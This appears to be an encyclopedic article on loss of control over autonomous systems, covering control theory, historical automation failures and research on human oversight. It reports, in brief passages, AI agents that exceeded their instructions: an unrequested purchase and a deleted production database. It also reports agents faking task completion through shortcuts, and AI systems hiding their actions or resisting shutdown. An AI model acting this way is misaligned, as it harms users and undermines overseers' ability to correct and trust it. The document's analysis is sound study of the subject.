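# Loss of Control over Autonomous and Intelligent Systems

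## What does it mean to control a machine, and to lose control of it?

Loss of control over an autonomous or intelligent system means that people can no longer reliably direct, correct or stop a machine that acts on its own. Alan Turing, I. J. Good and Norbert Wiener voiced this worry early in the history of computing, as Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) recount in the *International AI Safety Report*. The report is a review of the science by more than 100 experts and grew out of a 2023 government summit at Bletchley Park. People now use the phrase "loss of control" for events ranging from a shopping assistant buying something without asking to the extinction of humanity, and experts disagree about whether the most extreme of these events are plausible.

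An autonomous system selects and carries out actions without a person approving each one. A thermostat meets this definition, so a system can be autonomous without being intelligent. Narrow automation does one bounded job, such as trading shares, keeping an aircraft level or checking benefit claims. General-purpose AI, such as the models behind chatbots, can perform many kinds of task, including some its makers never specified. An AI agent is an AI system that pursues a goal over many steps, using tools such as a browser, code or an online account, with little or no supervision.

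Agency is a matter of degree. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (Uuk, Koivula and colleagues, 2026) adopts a scheme with four axes: autonomy, efficacy (roughly, how much the system can change in the world), the complexity of its goals, and generality. An agent with a credit card has a good deal of all four. A thermostat has plenty of autonomy but almost no generality, and a chatbot that only answers questions is the reverse.

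### What control requires

Much of the writing on loss of control does not say what control is, as Chin, Chiodo and colleagues (2026) point out in *Reframing AI Loss of Control*. They define it as the ability to set plausibly attainable goals and reliably achieve them. This excludes outcomes that would happen anyway, such as the sunrise, and outcomes that depend on luck, such as winning the lottery.

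They also express the idea as a function, f(g, s), which takes a goal g and a system s for reaching it and returns "yes" when the goal is plausible and the system is reliable. A person or organisation controls g if f(g, s) = yes for some system s available to them. Controlling g does not imply controlling any other goal, even one that forms part of g. For example, a shepherd with a dog can move a flock across a valley without controlling any single sheep.

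Controlling a machine requires four things. The heating in an office building, which Chin and colleagues use as a running example, illustrates each one and how it can fail. The company in the building wants the rooms between 18 and 22 degrees.

Someone must be able to set the target and change it later. Suppose a company turns one floor into a cold store for flowers after the only manager with the heating password has left. The heating still holds 20 degrees, and the flowers wilt. The company has lost control of the temperature even though no part of the machine has failed. It could also lose control if its departments could never agree on a target. Failing to set or change a target can also defeat the larger goals that the target serves. For example, a tourist who refuses to leave a blocked road to the airport misses the flight and therefore the holiday.

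The system also needs a working control loop, the repeated cycle of sensing a situation, deciding what to do and intervening. In a heating system, a thermometer in direct sunlight gives false readings, and a stuck valve prevents intervention. To make good decisions, a controller needs an adequate model of the thing it regulates, a result that Roger Conant and W. Ross Ashby published in 1970. A controller that ignores the half hour radiators need to warm up will keep adding heat until the room is too hot, then cut the heat until the room is too cold. People can carry out any step in the loop, but their presence alone does not amount to "meaningful human control", the standard that campaigners on autonomous weapons ask for.

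Even a perfect feedback loop can't keep a house warm in a blizzard if the boiler is too small. The general principle is Ashby's law of requisite variety, from the 1950s. Principia Cybernetica Web's *Law of Requisite Variety* states that the variety in a regulator must equal or exceed the variety in what it regulates. Variety here means roughly the number of different states or responses available.

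Suppose there are nine kinds of weather, the boiler has three settings, and under any one setting, different weather always produces a different room temperature. Each temperature can then occur in at most three kinds of weather, one for each setting. The nine kinds of weather must therefore produce at least three different temperatures, regardless of the settings chosen. To hold a single temperature in all nine, the boiler needs at least nine settings.

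Insulation breaks the second assumption because it reduces the effect of different weather indoors before the boiler does anything, so the boiler needs fewer responses. Principia Cybernetica Web's *The Law of Requisite Variety* calls this limit on the law buffering, and gives the example of a bacterium that finds food and avoids poison with only two actions, increasing or decreasing its random movement. A controller can therefore sometimes manage with few responses if its surroundings let each one work in many situations.

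Chin and colleagues extend the law in two useful ways. First, variety has a time dimension, so a thermostat that takes one reading a year will fail however large the boiler is. Second, a system may not do everything it can. If the manager caps the boiler at half power to save fuel, the unused half won't help heat the building in the blizzard.

Finally, the parts of a system must not work against the whole. Chin and colleagues count two goals as aligned if pursuing one helps to achieve the other, misaligned if pursuing one jeopardises the other, and irrelevant to each other if neither happens. If a heating unit has a target of 21 degrees and a cooling unit in the same room has a target of 19, each undoes the other's work. The room may stay comfortable while the company loses control of its energy bill. *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (Barrett, Bruvere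 and colleagues, 2025) applies to AI an established method from safety engineering that models a whole operation, including its people, as a structure of controllers and controlled processes. On this view, an accident can happen even when every component behaves as its designers intended.

Variety and alignment conflict, because rules that keep a contractor or a machine aligned also remove responses it may need when something goes wrong. The philosopher Ezio Di Nucci describes a similar "control paradox", in which keeping control of a high-level goal can mean giving up control at lower levels.

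Instructions to machines raise the same difficulty. In 2020 the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy distinguished four types of control, which Uuk and colleagues describe. Under explicit control a system follows orders to the letter, so if it is told to produce "as much heat as possible", it will do so even when the result is harmful. Under implicit control it applies common sense to orders, and under what Uuk and colleagues call intention-based control it works from a model of what the person probably wants. Under delegated control it acts on its own estimate of what people would approve, without waiting for an order. Yampolskiy regards literal obedience as unsafe and full delegation as loss of control. Between these extremes, giving a system more latitude to interpret orders protects against foolish ones but makes the system harder to predict.

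### Two official definitions

Two definitions matter most in policy, because broad groups of experts and officials negotiated both. In the glossary of the *International AI Safety Report*, loss of control means that one or more general-purpose AI systems operate outside anyone's control, with "no clear path to regaining control". The report's chapter on the subject uses a slightly different test, that regaining control is "either extremely costly or impossible". If the only way to regain control were to shut down every large data centre, the situation would meet the chapter's test because of the expense, but not the glossary's, because there would be a clear path.

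The European Union's Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI, a voluntary guide to complying with the EU's AI Act, sets a lower bar because its wording doesn't require the loss of control to last. It describes the risk as humans "losing the ability to reliably direct, modify, or shut down a model".

Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025), of the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, give an example that falls between the two. A user asked Operator, an OpenAI agent, to find the cheapest option for a purchase. Operator bought the item, although OpenAI had trained it to ask for consent before doing anything irreversible. The user had failed to reliably direct the system, so the event fits the Code on a literal reading. It falls far short of the Safety Report's definition because the agent was easy to stop. The same is true of another of their cases, in which a coding system wiped a company's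 production database after explicit instructions to change nothing.

Stix and colleagues doubt that the drafters of the Code meant to include such mishaps. The Code lists loss of control among its "systemic" risks, which must have a significant impact on the Union market, and one unwanted purchase does not. This is a persuasive reading of the regulation, but it does not settle what "loss of control" ordinarily means. The user's goal was to decide personally whether to buy, and the user lost control of that decision.

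### Degrees of loss

*Signals in the Noise* (2026), a study of how public information might reveal loss of control, includes an interview with a policy practitioner who finds the concept "poorly defined to date". Other industries have not settled on a definition either. In aviation, the phrase can mean only that an aircraft has departed from its intended flight path, which a pilot may well correct.

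Stix and colleagues respond by grading events on two axes, severity and persistence, from which they derive three degrees of loss of control. Severity is how many people an event affects and how badly. Persistence is how hard it is to stop the harm once it has begun, whether or not the damage already done can be reversed.

| Degree | Severity and persistence | Example | Concrete scenarios found |
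|---|---|---|---|
| Deviation | Some harm or inconvenience; easy to contain | Operator's unrequested purchase | 0 |
| Bounded loss of control | Great damage; containable, perhaps at great cost | An AI system locks administrators out of critical infrastructure, and recovery is slow | 8 |
| Strict loss of control | Maximal and permanent | Human extinction | 4 |

The counts come from a review of 130 works, which yielded 40 scenarios of loss of control. Only 12 were concrete enough for a cost estimate. Stix and colleagues converted each estimate to a score of 100 × log₁₀(dollars) / log₁₀(5.5 × 10¹⁴), so a loss of $550 trillion scores 100. They set the boundary between deviation and bounded loss at $1.4 billion, a score of 62, by adjusting for inflation a threshold that the US Department of Homeland Security used in 2011 for cyberattacks of national importance. The cheapest of the 12 scenarios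 would cost about $30 billion.

The categories are more useful than the plot behind them. Stix and colleagues used the same dollar estimate for severity and persistence because they considered the two nearly equivalent in these scenarios. Every point therefore lies on the diagonal, and the plot cannot distinguish a short disaster from a mild problem that never ends. Because no scenario falls below the line, they also infer that "loss of control" does not properly cover deviations. That inference seems hasty, since people who write scenarios about AI tend to write about catastrophes, and few would publish one about a deviation such as an unwanted grocery order.

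Their better argument for the exclusion is practical: if every mishap counts as loss of control, officials will hear too many false alarms and stop listening. They still accept that some deviations may be early warnings of something worse, and that it may be hard to identify when control was lost until the damage appears.

### Active and passive loss, and whose control it is

How the loss comes about matters as much as its size. In active loss of control, an AI system behaves in ways that undermine human oversight, for instance by hiding what it does or resisting shutdown. In passive loss, people hand over decisions because they trust the system or because competitors are doing the same, until the decisions are too complex or opaque for anyone to oversee. Barrett and colleagues add that either kind may be sudden or gradual, and that someone may even intend it. Bengio and colleagues, in their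 chapter on loss of control, and Uuk and colleagues consider only the active kind, so their conclusions about the evidence do not extend to the passive kind.

Chin and colleagues point out that people can lose control without any machine gaining it. A court swamped with fake AI-generated evidence can no longer do its job, even though no AI system has taken it over. In Ashby's terms, the disturbances have outgrown the court's responses.

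It also matters who is losing control. Uuk and colleagues ask whether the developer has lost the ability to predict or steer the system. They distinguish this from alignment, which is whether a system pursues the objectives a given party intends. A system fully aligned with its developer stays under the developer's control. Outside safeguards might also keep a misaligned system under control, though researchers dispute whether they would work on very capable systems. But alignment with the developer can leave users with less control, as when a model has been trained to refuse what a user asks for. The public may have no say over either party. A company could therefore keep full control of a product while society loses the ability to set or revise the goals the product serves.

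Some scholars question whether control is the right goal. The social theorists Watson and Brezovec hold that nobody can command a social system from outside, only perturb it. Chin and colleagues reply that watching how a system works and shaping its conditions is much of what they mean by control, and they seem to be right when the aim is to tell steerable situations from unsteerable ones. The philosopher Sven Nyholm objects on moral grounds. He argues that self-control is usually good but control over others can be a grave wrong, as in slavery, so some forms of control over AI systems might also be bad. Vacek replied to Nyholm in 2023, defending limited yet considerable control over AI. Chin and colleagues don't need to take a side, because their definition concerns people's hold on the things they care about, such as food, friendship and working institutions, and directly commanding a machine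 is only one way to keep that hold.

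## How do people lose control of narrow automation?

People can lose control of a machine without general intelligence if it acts faster than they can follow. Wiener (1960) made this argument in *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation*, published in *Science*. Norbert Wiener was an MIT mathematician who founded cybernetics, the study of control and communication in machines and living things. He was answering a popular view that a machine can only give back what its makers put into it, so they can always step in and change its course.

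Wiener replied that a machine can outperform people at a task without being cleverer than they are, and that people may not understand how it did the task until long after it has finished. They can still criticise what it did, but too late for the criticism to be useful. In the same way, a car may hit a wall before the driver can react to seeing it.

People can lose control of a machine they are able to stop if they don't know that it needs stopping. Wiener compared this with locomotor ataxia, a disorder in which patients may have sound muscles and motor nerves but can't stand because they can't reliably sense their body's position. Similarly, the owner of a bottle factory that runs for maximum output can switch it off at any time, but may go bankrupt from unsaleable stock before learning that production should have stopped six months earlier.

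The bottle factory isn't especially fast, so speed alone does not explain the loss. If harm builds up at a steady rate r, the total is roughly r × (time to notice + time to diagnose + time to stop). Fast machines raise r, and poor information lengthens the first two delays. Wiener concluded that people who cannot interfere with a machine once it has started had better be sure its purpose is the one they really want and not "a colorful imitation of it".

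### Samuel's reply

Wiener's best evidence came from programs that learned to play checkers. Arthur Samuel of IBM, who had written the best known of them, published a rebuttal in *Science* four months later. He wrote that a machine "is not a genie" and has no will, in a passage quoted in Today in Science History's *Arthur L. Samuel Quotes*. He argued that any intentions a machine seems to have are the programmer's, or "subsidiary intentions" that follow from them by rules the programmer specified. Except for occasional malfunctions, he held, a machine produces only what people have put into it.

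Wiener describes game-playing machines that score each legal move by adding up weighted factors, such as pieces and mobility, and play the move with the highest score. From time to time, the machine stops playing and works out which weights would have fitted the games it won. In *Some Studies in Machine Learning Using the Game of Checkers*, Samuel (1959) reported giving a computer the rules, a sense of direction and an incomplete list of factors. He did not specify the weights, or even whether a given factor helped or hurt. After 8 or 10 hours of play, the computer could learn to play better than the person who had programmed it.

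Samuel was right that the program's purpose came from him, since he chose the goal of winning and wrote the rule for adjusting the weights. But he could not have predicted its moves in general, because if he could, he would have played as well as it did. Wiener's claim that such machines escape the "completely effective control" of their makers requires only that the makers cannot predict what the machines will do. Someone who sets a goal and cannot foresee how a machine will pursue it may find out too late that the goal was a bad one.

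Samuel never accepted this. In *Artificial Intelligence*, Samuel (1962) called the technology "neither a myth nor a threat to man", and in comments drafted on an earlier Wiener paper, Samuel (1981) dismissed the later warnings as "almost paranoid". But he endorsed Wiener's milder view from 1952, that the danger in machines is "a material embodiment of our own stupidities and shortcomings". That description fits the accidents below, since no machine involved had a will and the programs at fault had not learned anything.

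### The Flash Crash, 2010

On the afternoon of 6 May 2010, US share prices collapsed and recovered in about half an hour. The Dow Jones index fell by nearly 1,000 points before closing down 348. The SEC and the CFTC, which regulate securities and futures respectively, investigated together. MarketWatch's *SEC, CFTC blame algorithm for flash crash* (2010) contains an edited summary of their report.

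Investors were already nervous about European government debt. At 2:32 p.m. a mutual fund group began to sell 75,000 E-Mini contracts (futures on the S&P 500 share index) worth about $4.1 billion. It used a program that aimed to sell at 9% of the volume traded in the previous minute, regardless of price or time. The group had made a sale at least this large within the previous year, using a mixture of manual trading and programs that did consider price and time. The first 75,000 contracts of that sale took more than five hours to sell, compared with 20 minutes for this entire order.

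High-frequency traders, whose computers buy and sell very rapidly and keep small holdings, bought many of the first contracts and soon began trading them with one another. Between 2:45:13 and 2:45:27 they traded more than 27,000 contracts but added only about 200 to their holdings. The program was set to sell 9% of trading volume, and all of these trades counted, so it was supposed to sell about 2,400 more contracts, 12 times as many as the traders had absorbed. The price had fallen by about 3% in the previous four minutes and fell another 1.7% in those 15 seconds.

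So the program failed at sensing and deciding. It measured trading volume instead of how many contracts people wanted to buy and keep. Its rule also left out the price, which would have shown that buyers were running out.

At 2:45:28 an automatic safeguard at the Chicago Mercantile Exchange halted E-Mini trading for five seconds. Buyers returned, and when trading resumed the price steadied and then rose. The halt worked by interrupting the loop between the selling program and other traders' programs. Nobody stopped the selling program itself, which ran until about 2:51 as the market rose.

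Other pauses made things worse. Many trading firms had set their systems to stop after sudden price moves so that staff could check whether the prices were real or a data error. Some staff feared a catastrophe they hadn't yet heard about. Many firms pulled out of the market. Some went back to trading by hand but could not keep up with nearly ten times the usual volume. With so few buyers left, some shares traded for as little as a penny or as much as $100,000. These prices were "stub quotes", placeholders that firms post only to meet a duty to quote something.

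By about 3 p.m. most prices were back to normal. The exchanges and FINRA, the brokerage industry's self-regulator, later cancelled more than 20,000 trades in over 300 securities, all made at prices at least 60% above or below their 2:40 levels. Regulators introduced circuit breakers for individual shares, which paused trading in a share for five minutes after its price moved 10%.

CME Group (2010), which owns the Chicago exchange, objected to the emphasis on one order. It argued that the sale was a genuine hedge and made up only 1.3% of the day's E-Mini volume and less than 9% of volume while it was running. The second figure is a poor defence because the fund group had set the program to sell at 9% of volume, and much of that volume was the same contracts changing hands. Comparing the order with lasting demand is more informative. Between 2:32 and 2:45, among investors who were not just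 trading in and out, sellers sold more than 80,000 contracts net and buyers bought only about 50,000. The program sold about 35,000 of those contracts, more than the whole gap. CME Group's denial that the order was the only cause is better supported. *Crash Cart* (Chilton, 2010), a statement by a CFTC commissioner, also concluded that there was "no one culprit".

### Knight Capital, 2012

The Flash Crash involved many firms' programs, but on 1 August 2012 Knight Capital, a US broker, lost control of just one of its own. The SEC's *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013) traces the error back nine years. The document is a settlement order, and Knight neither admitted nor denied its findings.

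Knight's order router took a customer's order and split it into smaller orders for the exchanges. One old feature of the router, Power Peg, relied on a counter to stop sending small orders once the customer's order was filled. Knight stopped using Power Peg in 2003 but left the code in place. In 2005 its programmers moved the counter and did not test whether Power Peg still worked. In July 2012 Knight installed new code, which reused the flag that had once switched Power Peg on. A technician failed to install the new code on one of the eight servers, and nobody checked the installation.

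When the market opened, that server treated the flag as an instruction to run Power Peg. With no counter to stop it, the server kept sending orders for customer requests it had already filled. Another part of Knight's system had recorded that these requests were filled, but the router did not receive this information. While processing 212 customer orders, Knight made over 4 million trades in 45 minutes, or about 1,500 a second. It ended up with about $6.65 billion in unwanted positions and lost more than $460 million.

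That is about $10 million a minute. If a well-drilled team had needed five minutes to notice the problem, agree that it was real and disconnect the router, Knight would still have lost about $51 million at the average rate, though losses on share positions do not build up so evenly. The account where the positions collected had a limit of $2 million. The positions grew by about $2.5 million a second on average, which would have taken them past the limit in under a second. Only a program could have enforced the limit that quickly, but Knight had not linked the limit to anything that could block orders.

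Speed is only part of the explanation, because Knight had warning before the market opened. From about 8:01 a.m. until the opening at 9:30, an internal system sent staff 97 e-mails that named the router and the error "Power Peg disabled". Knight had not designed these messages as alerts, and staff did not generally read them. The main tool for monitoring risk didn't display the limits or raise an alarm, and it lagged when trading was heavy. Senior staff did see a large position building up at the opening, but the account mixed positions from several sources, and they could not quickly tell which sources were responsible. This is close to Wiener's ataxia, because Knight could have disconnected the router but its staff did not have a usable picture of what the router was doing.

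Their first attempts to intervene also failed. Engineers looked for the fault while the router was still trading, and at one point they removed the new code from the seven servers where it was working, which made Power Peg run on those servers as well. Knight had no procedure for deciding when to disconnect a faulty system. The firm regained control of the router when the orders stopped, but by then it owned the shares. Finextra's *Knight Capital reaches 12m SEC settlement over IT meltdown* reports that a group of investors saved the firm from bankruptcy and that it later merged with a rival, Getco.

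### The Boeing 737 MAX, 2018 and 2019

Two Boeing 737 MAX crashes killed 346 people. Lion Air flight 610 fell into the sea 13 minutes after leaving Jakarta in October 2018, killing all 189 aboard, and Ethiopian Airlines flight 302 crashed six minutes after take-off in March 2019, killing all 157, according to JURIST's *House committee finds failings at Boeing and FAA in 737 MAX probe* (2020).

Both aircraft had a flight-control function called MCAS, which could push the nose down automatically when the wing met the air at too steep an angle. KNKT's *Final Report B38M (PK-LQP) en route northeast of Jakarta Indonesia* (2019), from the Indonesian accident investigation, found that MCAS on the Lion Air jet took this angle from a single faulty sensor, and that Boeing had not told pilots that MCAS existed. MCAS followed its rule correctly on a false reading, so the machine failed in sensing, and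 it was Boeing that had decided to rely on one sensor.

Boeing was counting on the pilots to intervene, and its engineers followed US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) guidance in assuming that a crew would respond to a change in flight conditions within three seconds. AirlineRatings' *Lion Air MAX report finds Boeing, airline, pilots contributed to tragedy* reports that the Lion Air pilots took longer. MCAS also activated repeatedly, and Boeing had not tested in a simulator how a false sensor reading could cause this. The KNKT concluded that the crew did not understand the malfunction or know how to resolve it. Three seconds might be enough for a pilot who already knows what is wrong, but it is very little time to work out which of several warnings to believe. People who supervise automation also tend to trust it too much or lose practice at taking over.

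The same aircraft had a similar problem on its previous flight. That crew used cockpit switches to cut power to the motor that MCAS was driving, and landed safely. They recorded the problem incompletely, and maintenance staff did not fix it. The next crew had the same switches but did not use them, which closely matches Wiener's point.

But the Ethiopian crash shows that information may not be enough either, because stopping a machine does not necessarily undo what it has already done. By then Boeing had issued instructions to pilots, and according to the Ethiopian investigators' preliminary report, the crew used the switches. They then could not move the tail surface by hand to bring the nose back up. They restored the power, and MCAS pushed the nose down again.

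Neither of these crews regained control. Regulators regained control of the fleet only after the second crash, by grounding every 737 MAX. Boeing then redesigned MCAS to compare two sensors. Investigators also blamed more than the software. *Lion Air Flight 610* (Molloy, 2019) notes that the Indonesian investigators listed nine contributing factors. *After 18-Month Investigation, Chairs DeFazio and Larsen Release Final Committee Report* (majority staff of the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure, 2020) blamed Boeing's technical assumptions, its management's lack of transparency and "grossly insufficient oversight" by the FAA.

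### Are such accidents normal?

The sociologist Charles Perrow argued in *Normal Accidents* (1984), a book prompted by the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant, that some systems will eventually have serious accidents whatever precautions people take. He called these accidents "normal" because they follow from how the system is built, not because they are common. Investigators could name a precaution that would have prevented or lessened each accident, but Perrow considered this misleading.

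Systems that combine complex interaction with tight coupling are prone to such accidents. In complex interaction, parts affect each other in ways that nobody planned and operators cannot readily see. In tight coupling, one step follows another so quickly or rigidly that there is no slack for recovery. A nuclear plant has both properties. A university is complex but loosely coupled, so people have time to fix a problem in one department. A dam is tightly coupled, but its parts affect one another in simple ways that its operators can follow.

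Adding safeguards may not help much, because each one is another part that can interact with the rest. According to Perrow, managing such systems requires both people on the spot who are free to improvise, because the systems are complex, and strict central procedures, because tight coupling leaves no time to improvise. He did not think one organisation could do both well, and he recommended giving up nuclear power and nuclear weapons.

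The Flash Crash fits this theory best. No part was broken, the programs interacted in a way none of their owners had planned, and the firms' own safety pauses added to the damage. Knight is a weaker example. An old flag did interact with a forgotten feature in an unplanned way, but the SEC found that simply double-checking the installation could have prevented the whole event. The 737 MAX is weaker still, since relying on one sensor is a recognisable design error. Barrett and colleagues observe that traditional hazard analysis works well when an accident can be traced to a broken component, so it should have had a good chance of catching the 737 MAX's flaw.

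Perrow's main critics were a group at Berkeley that included Todd La Porte, Karlene Roberts and Gene Rochlin. From the 1980s they studied organisations that ran dangerous, complicated operations with very few serious accidents, such as US Navy aircraft carriers and air traffic control. These "high-reliability organisations" trained constantly, had people check each other's work and treated small errors as warnings about the whole system. They also seemed to avoid Perrow's dilemma. A carrier's crew follows a strict hierarchy in routine work, but when flying is intense, decisions pass to whoever knows most about the problem, and even junior sailors can halt a landing.

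In October 2011 one of Knight's trading desks accidentally used test data in live trading and lost nearly $7.5 million. Knight changed that system but did not ask whether other systems could also send bad orders. A high-reliability organisation would probably have asked, and might have found the missing controls on the router.

The Berkeley research shows that good organisation can make accidents much rarer, but not that every organisation can manage this. Navies and air traffic controllers have had decades of practice with fairly stable technology, and can put safety ahead of profit more easily than a broker can. Scott Sagan tested both theories on the history of US nuclear weapons in *The Limits of Safety* (1993). He found a string of near misses even though the military had tried hard to be reliable, which favoured Perrow's theory. The dispute is difficult to settle, because a follower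 of Perrow can say that any organisation with a good record has been lucky so far, and a critic can say that any organisation that has an accident was not really reliable.

A recent failure shows how coupling can appear unexpectedly. On 20 December 2025, a power cut put out traffic lights across much of San Francisco, and Waymo's driverless taxis stopped at junctions and blocked traffic until the company suspended its service. Waymo explained a few days later that its cars treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, but sometimes ask remote staff to confirm that it is safe to go. The cars had crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, but so many requests arrived together that some cars had to wait. On an ordinary day, one taxi's request hardly affects another's. During the power cut, the taxis became coupled because they relied on the same remote staff, and a precaution that is sensible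 for a single car contributed to the blockages.

### What limited the damage

Knight's router could only trade shares, and MCAS could only move part of an aircraft's tail. Their errors were large but could not spread to other activities. This meant that people knew where to look and what to disconnect, and that Knight bore most of the financial loss from its router's error.

It also mattered how obvious the fault was. A sound company's shares are clearly worth more than a penny, so the exchanges could agree on the same day to cancel the worst trades. The fault in the 737 MAX was harder to recognise. It first appeared as an incomplete entry in a maintenance record, then as a single crash with several possible causes. The pattern became clear only after a second crash nearly five months later. Wiener's factory owner, who sees only a busy production line, would find the fault hardest to recognise.

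Finally, people could stop the machine in a way it could not override. The exchange could halt trading, Knight could disconnect its router, and Waymo could recall its cars. MCAS counteracted the pilots by pushing the nose down again after they had raised it, but it followed a fixed rule. When the crew of the earlier Lion Air flight cut power to the motor, MCAS had no other way to move the tail.

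## Does a human in the loop keep a system under control?

The most common safeguard against failures like these is to give a person authority over what the machine does. A person "in the loop" must approve an action before it happens. A person "on the loop" watches and can step in, as Boeing expected the 737 MAX pilots to do. When OpenAI announced an agent mode for ChatGPT in 2025, it told users they were "always in control" because the agent would ask permission before doing anything of consequence (Passi and Singh, 2026, *The Oversight Fallacy*). Governments also rely on human oversight. *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (Green, 2021) covers 41 policy documents that call for it, and Article 14 of the EU's AI Act now requires it for high-risk systems.

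Having a human in the loop works as a safeguard only if that person notices a bad action in time and is willing to stop it. Since the 1940s, psychologists and engineers have studied how well people do this, and most of their findings are discouraging.

### The ironies of automation

In the classic paper *Ironies of Automation*, the psychologist Bainbridge (1983) observed that designers automate industrial plants because they think operators are unreliable, then leave operators the tasks they could not work out how to automate. Operators also have to take over when the automatic system fails. The plant is probably behaving strangely then, so the job needs more skill than usual.

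Automation takes away the practice operators need to control a plant well by hand. Experienced operators can change a plant's output smoothly with few adjustments, while beginners overshoot and correct repeatedly. Manual skill fades without use, so an expert who has spent years watching automatic controls may perform like a beginner again. Operators also need to know what the plant is currently doing. Bainbridge noted that people about to take manual control might arrive 15 to 30 minutes early to get a feel for the process, which isn't possible in an emergency. The problem was partly hidden in the first automated plants because their operators had learned the work by hand, but later generations would not have that experience.

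Air France flight 447 crashed in 2009 in much this way. According to *Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019), ice blocked the airspeed sensors and the autopilot disconnected. The two pilots at the controls had spent most of their flying hours in aircraft where their main job was to monitor automation. One pulled the nose up and kept it up after a stall warning, although recovering from a stall requires lowering the nose. The angle became so steep that the computer rejected the reading and silenced the warning. Whenever a pilot correctly lowered the nose, the reading became valid again and the warning returned. The aircraft hit the Atlantic 4 minutes and 20 seconds after the sensors froze, killing all 228 people aboard.

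Bainbridge claimed that monitoring itself can be "an impossible task". If a company installs a computer because it makes better decisions than the operator, the operator can't check those decisions by making them again. Bainbridge wrote that a person could judge only whether the computer's decisions were broadly acceptable. That is enough for some checks. An operator who can't tell whether a valve setting is the best one may still see that a tank is about to overflow. Similarly, someone who could not have written an agent's code can still refuse to let the agent delete a customer database.

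### Watching for rare events

Even an easy check becomes hard when the problem almost never occurs. In 1943 the Royal Air Force wanted to know why its airborne radar operators were missing German submarines, and the psychologist Norman Mackworth built a laboratory version of their job. People watched a clock hand move in regular steps for two hours and reported the occasional double step. Their accuracy fell steeply in the first half hour and more slowly after that (Hemmerich, Luna and colleagues, 2025, *Understanding vigilance and its decrement*). The National Academies' *Vigilance and Target Detection* puts the initial fall at about 10%.

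A later experiment found a much larger effect. In *Neural signatures of vigilance decrements predict behavioural errors before they occur*, Karimi-Rouzbahani, Woolgar and Rich (2021) asked 21 students to watch dots move towards an object in the middle of a screen. Most dots turned aside at a marked point. If one didn't, the student had to press a button before it hit the object. Each student spent about half an hour on each of two versions, one in which 50% of the relevant dots failed to turn and one in which only 6% did.

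In the 50% version, students missed 29% of these dots at first and about 17% once they had practised. In the 6% version, they missed 40% at first and 76% by the end. The 76% figure is rough, because each block of the task contained only two such dots per student. But misses fell in one version and rose in the other, and general tiredness can't explain that, since both lasted equally long and half the students did them in the opposite order.

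Researchers disagree about why detection declines. *The vigilance decrement* (Klein and Feltmate, 2025) recounts that many have used signal detection theory since the early 1960s. The theory distinguishes sensitivity (d′), which is how well an observer can tell a signal from the background, from the criterion, which is how much evidence the observer requires before reporting a signal. Some experiments found that sensitivity fell during a long watch, and others found only that people became more reluctant to report. People may also stop looking. In Mackworth's studies, a break, a telephone call or feedback on performance reduced or removed the decline, but urging people to pay attention had no effect. This suggests that asking users to check the output, which is the main safeguard in many AI products, may not work well.

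### Believing the machine

Even an alert person may approve a bad action because a machine recommended it. This tendency to accept a machine's output when other evidence should prompt doubt is called automation bias. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI's effects on clinical reasoning, describes an experiment in which Dratsch and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to rate 50 mammograms on a standard scale of suspicion. Each image came with a rating supposedly made by a new AI product. The first 10 ratings were correct, to build trust, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

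Inexperienced radiologists rated 79.7% of mammograms correctly when the AI's suggested rating was right, but only 19.8% when it was wrong. For very experienced radiologists, the share fell from 82.3% to 45.5%. The AI was fictitious and wrong in 30% of the later cases, so these figures are not a forecast of hospital performance, but they do show that expertise is only a partial defence against wrong suggestions. The opening run of correct ratings is realistic, since any good system builds up such a record. Passi and Singh argue for this reason that a highly reliable agent can be harder to oversee than an unreliable one.

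*Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* describes a simulation with 223 health professionals. Correct AI advice made them far more accurate, but incorrect advice made them less accurate than they were with no advice.

People can also make too little use of good advice. *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI* describes a 2024 trial in which physicians diagnosed written cases. They scored 76% with a language model's help and 74% without it, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The model alone scored 16 percentage points higher than the unaided physicians. A human check can therefore reduce accuracy, which gives organisations a reason to drop it or turn it into a formality.

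Some evidence from real clinics is more reassuring. *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions*, a randomised trial, compared the notes of physicians who had a chatbot's help with the notes of those who did not. A statistical classifier could barely distinguish the two sets, which suggests that the physicians were not just copying the chatbot's assessments. The comparison does not show whether they would have caught a seriously mistaken assessment.

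### Approving what agents do

AI agents combine these problems. An agent's user is trying to get something done while approving steps, following the plan and foreseeing side effects. The agent can produce reasoning and actions faster than anyone can read them. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, call the result "approval fatigue", in which users keep approving requests but stop paying close attention to them. They cite research by Dhanorkar and colleagues in which experienced developers supervising coding agents treated an agent's plan as a faithful guide to what it would do, and assumed that code was correct if it passed its tests. These are sensible ways to save time, but they fail when the agent departs from its plan or the tests miss a fault.

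During fieldwork in a computational biology laboratory, Passi and Singh saw that agents sometimes seemed to have completed a task, and only a closer look revealed that they had taken a shortcut or used misaligned data. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026) also focuses on how people locate and define an agent's errors, which they must do before they can correct them.

Mitchell and colleagues go further and argue that people become less able to supervise agents the more they do it ("oversight degrades the overseer"). The evidence in their position paper is uneven. Decades of research support the claim that attention fades during a session. The evidence for a lasting loss of skill is thinner, and some of it is only loosely related to oversight, such as a study in which people who wrote essays with a language model showed weaker brain connectivity.

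Mitchell and colleagues also describe how tired reviewers could make future systems harder to review. Developers often train models on human approval. If reviewers start to approve whatever reads smoothly, and developers count each approval as a success, training will favour confident summaries and simplified plans, which the next reviewers will find even easier to approve without thinking. This can happen without anyone intending it. They call the loop "potential", and the evidence for it is indirect, such as the finding that users tend to prefer and trust models that flatter them.

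In reply to the objection that people will adapt to agents as they did to search engines, Mitchell and colleagues say that a search engine returns pages for a user to judge, whereas an agent acts. In the experiment with the dots, practice helped only when there were plenty of errors to find, which is another reason to doubt that people will adapt. Better explanations may not solve the problem either. Green cites experiments in which explanations made people trust an algorithm more even when it was wrong.

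### How much can reviewers catch?

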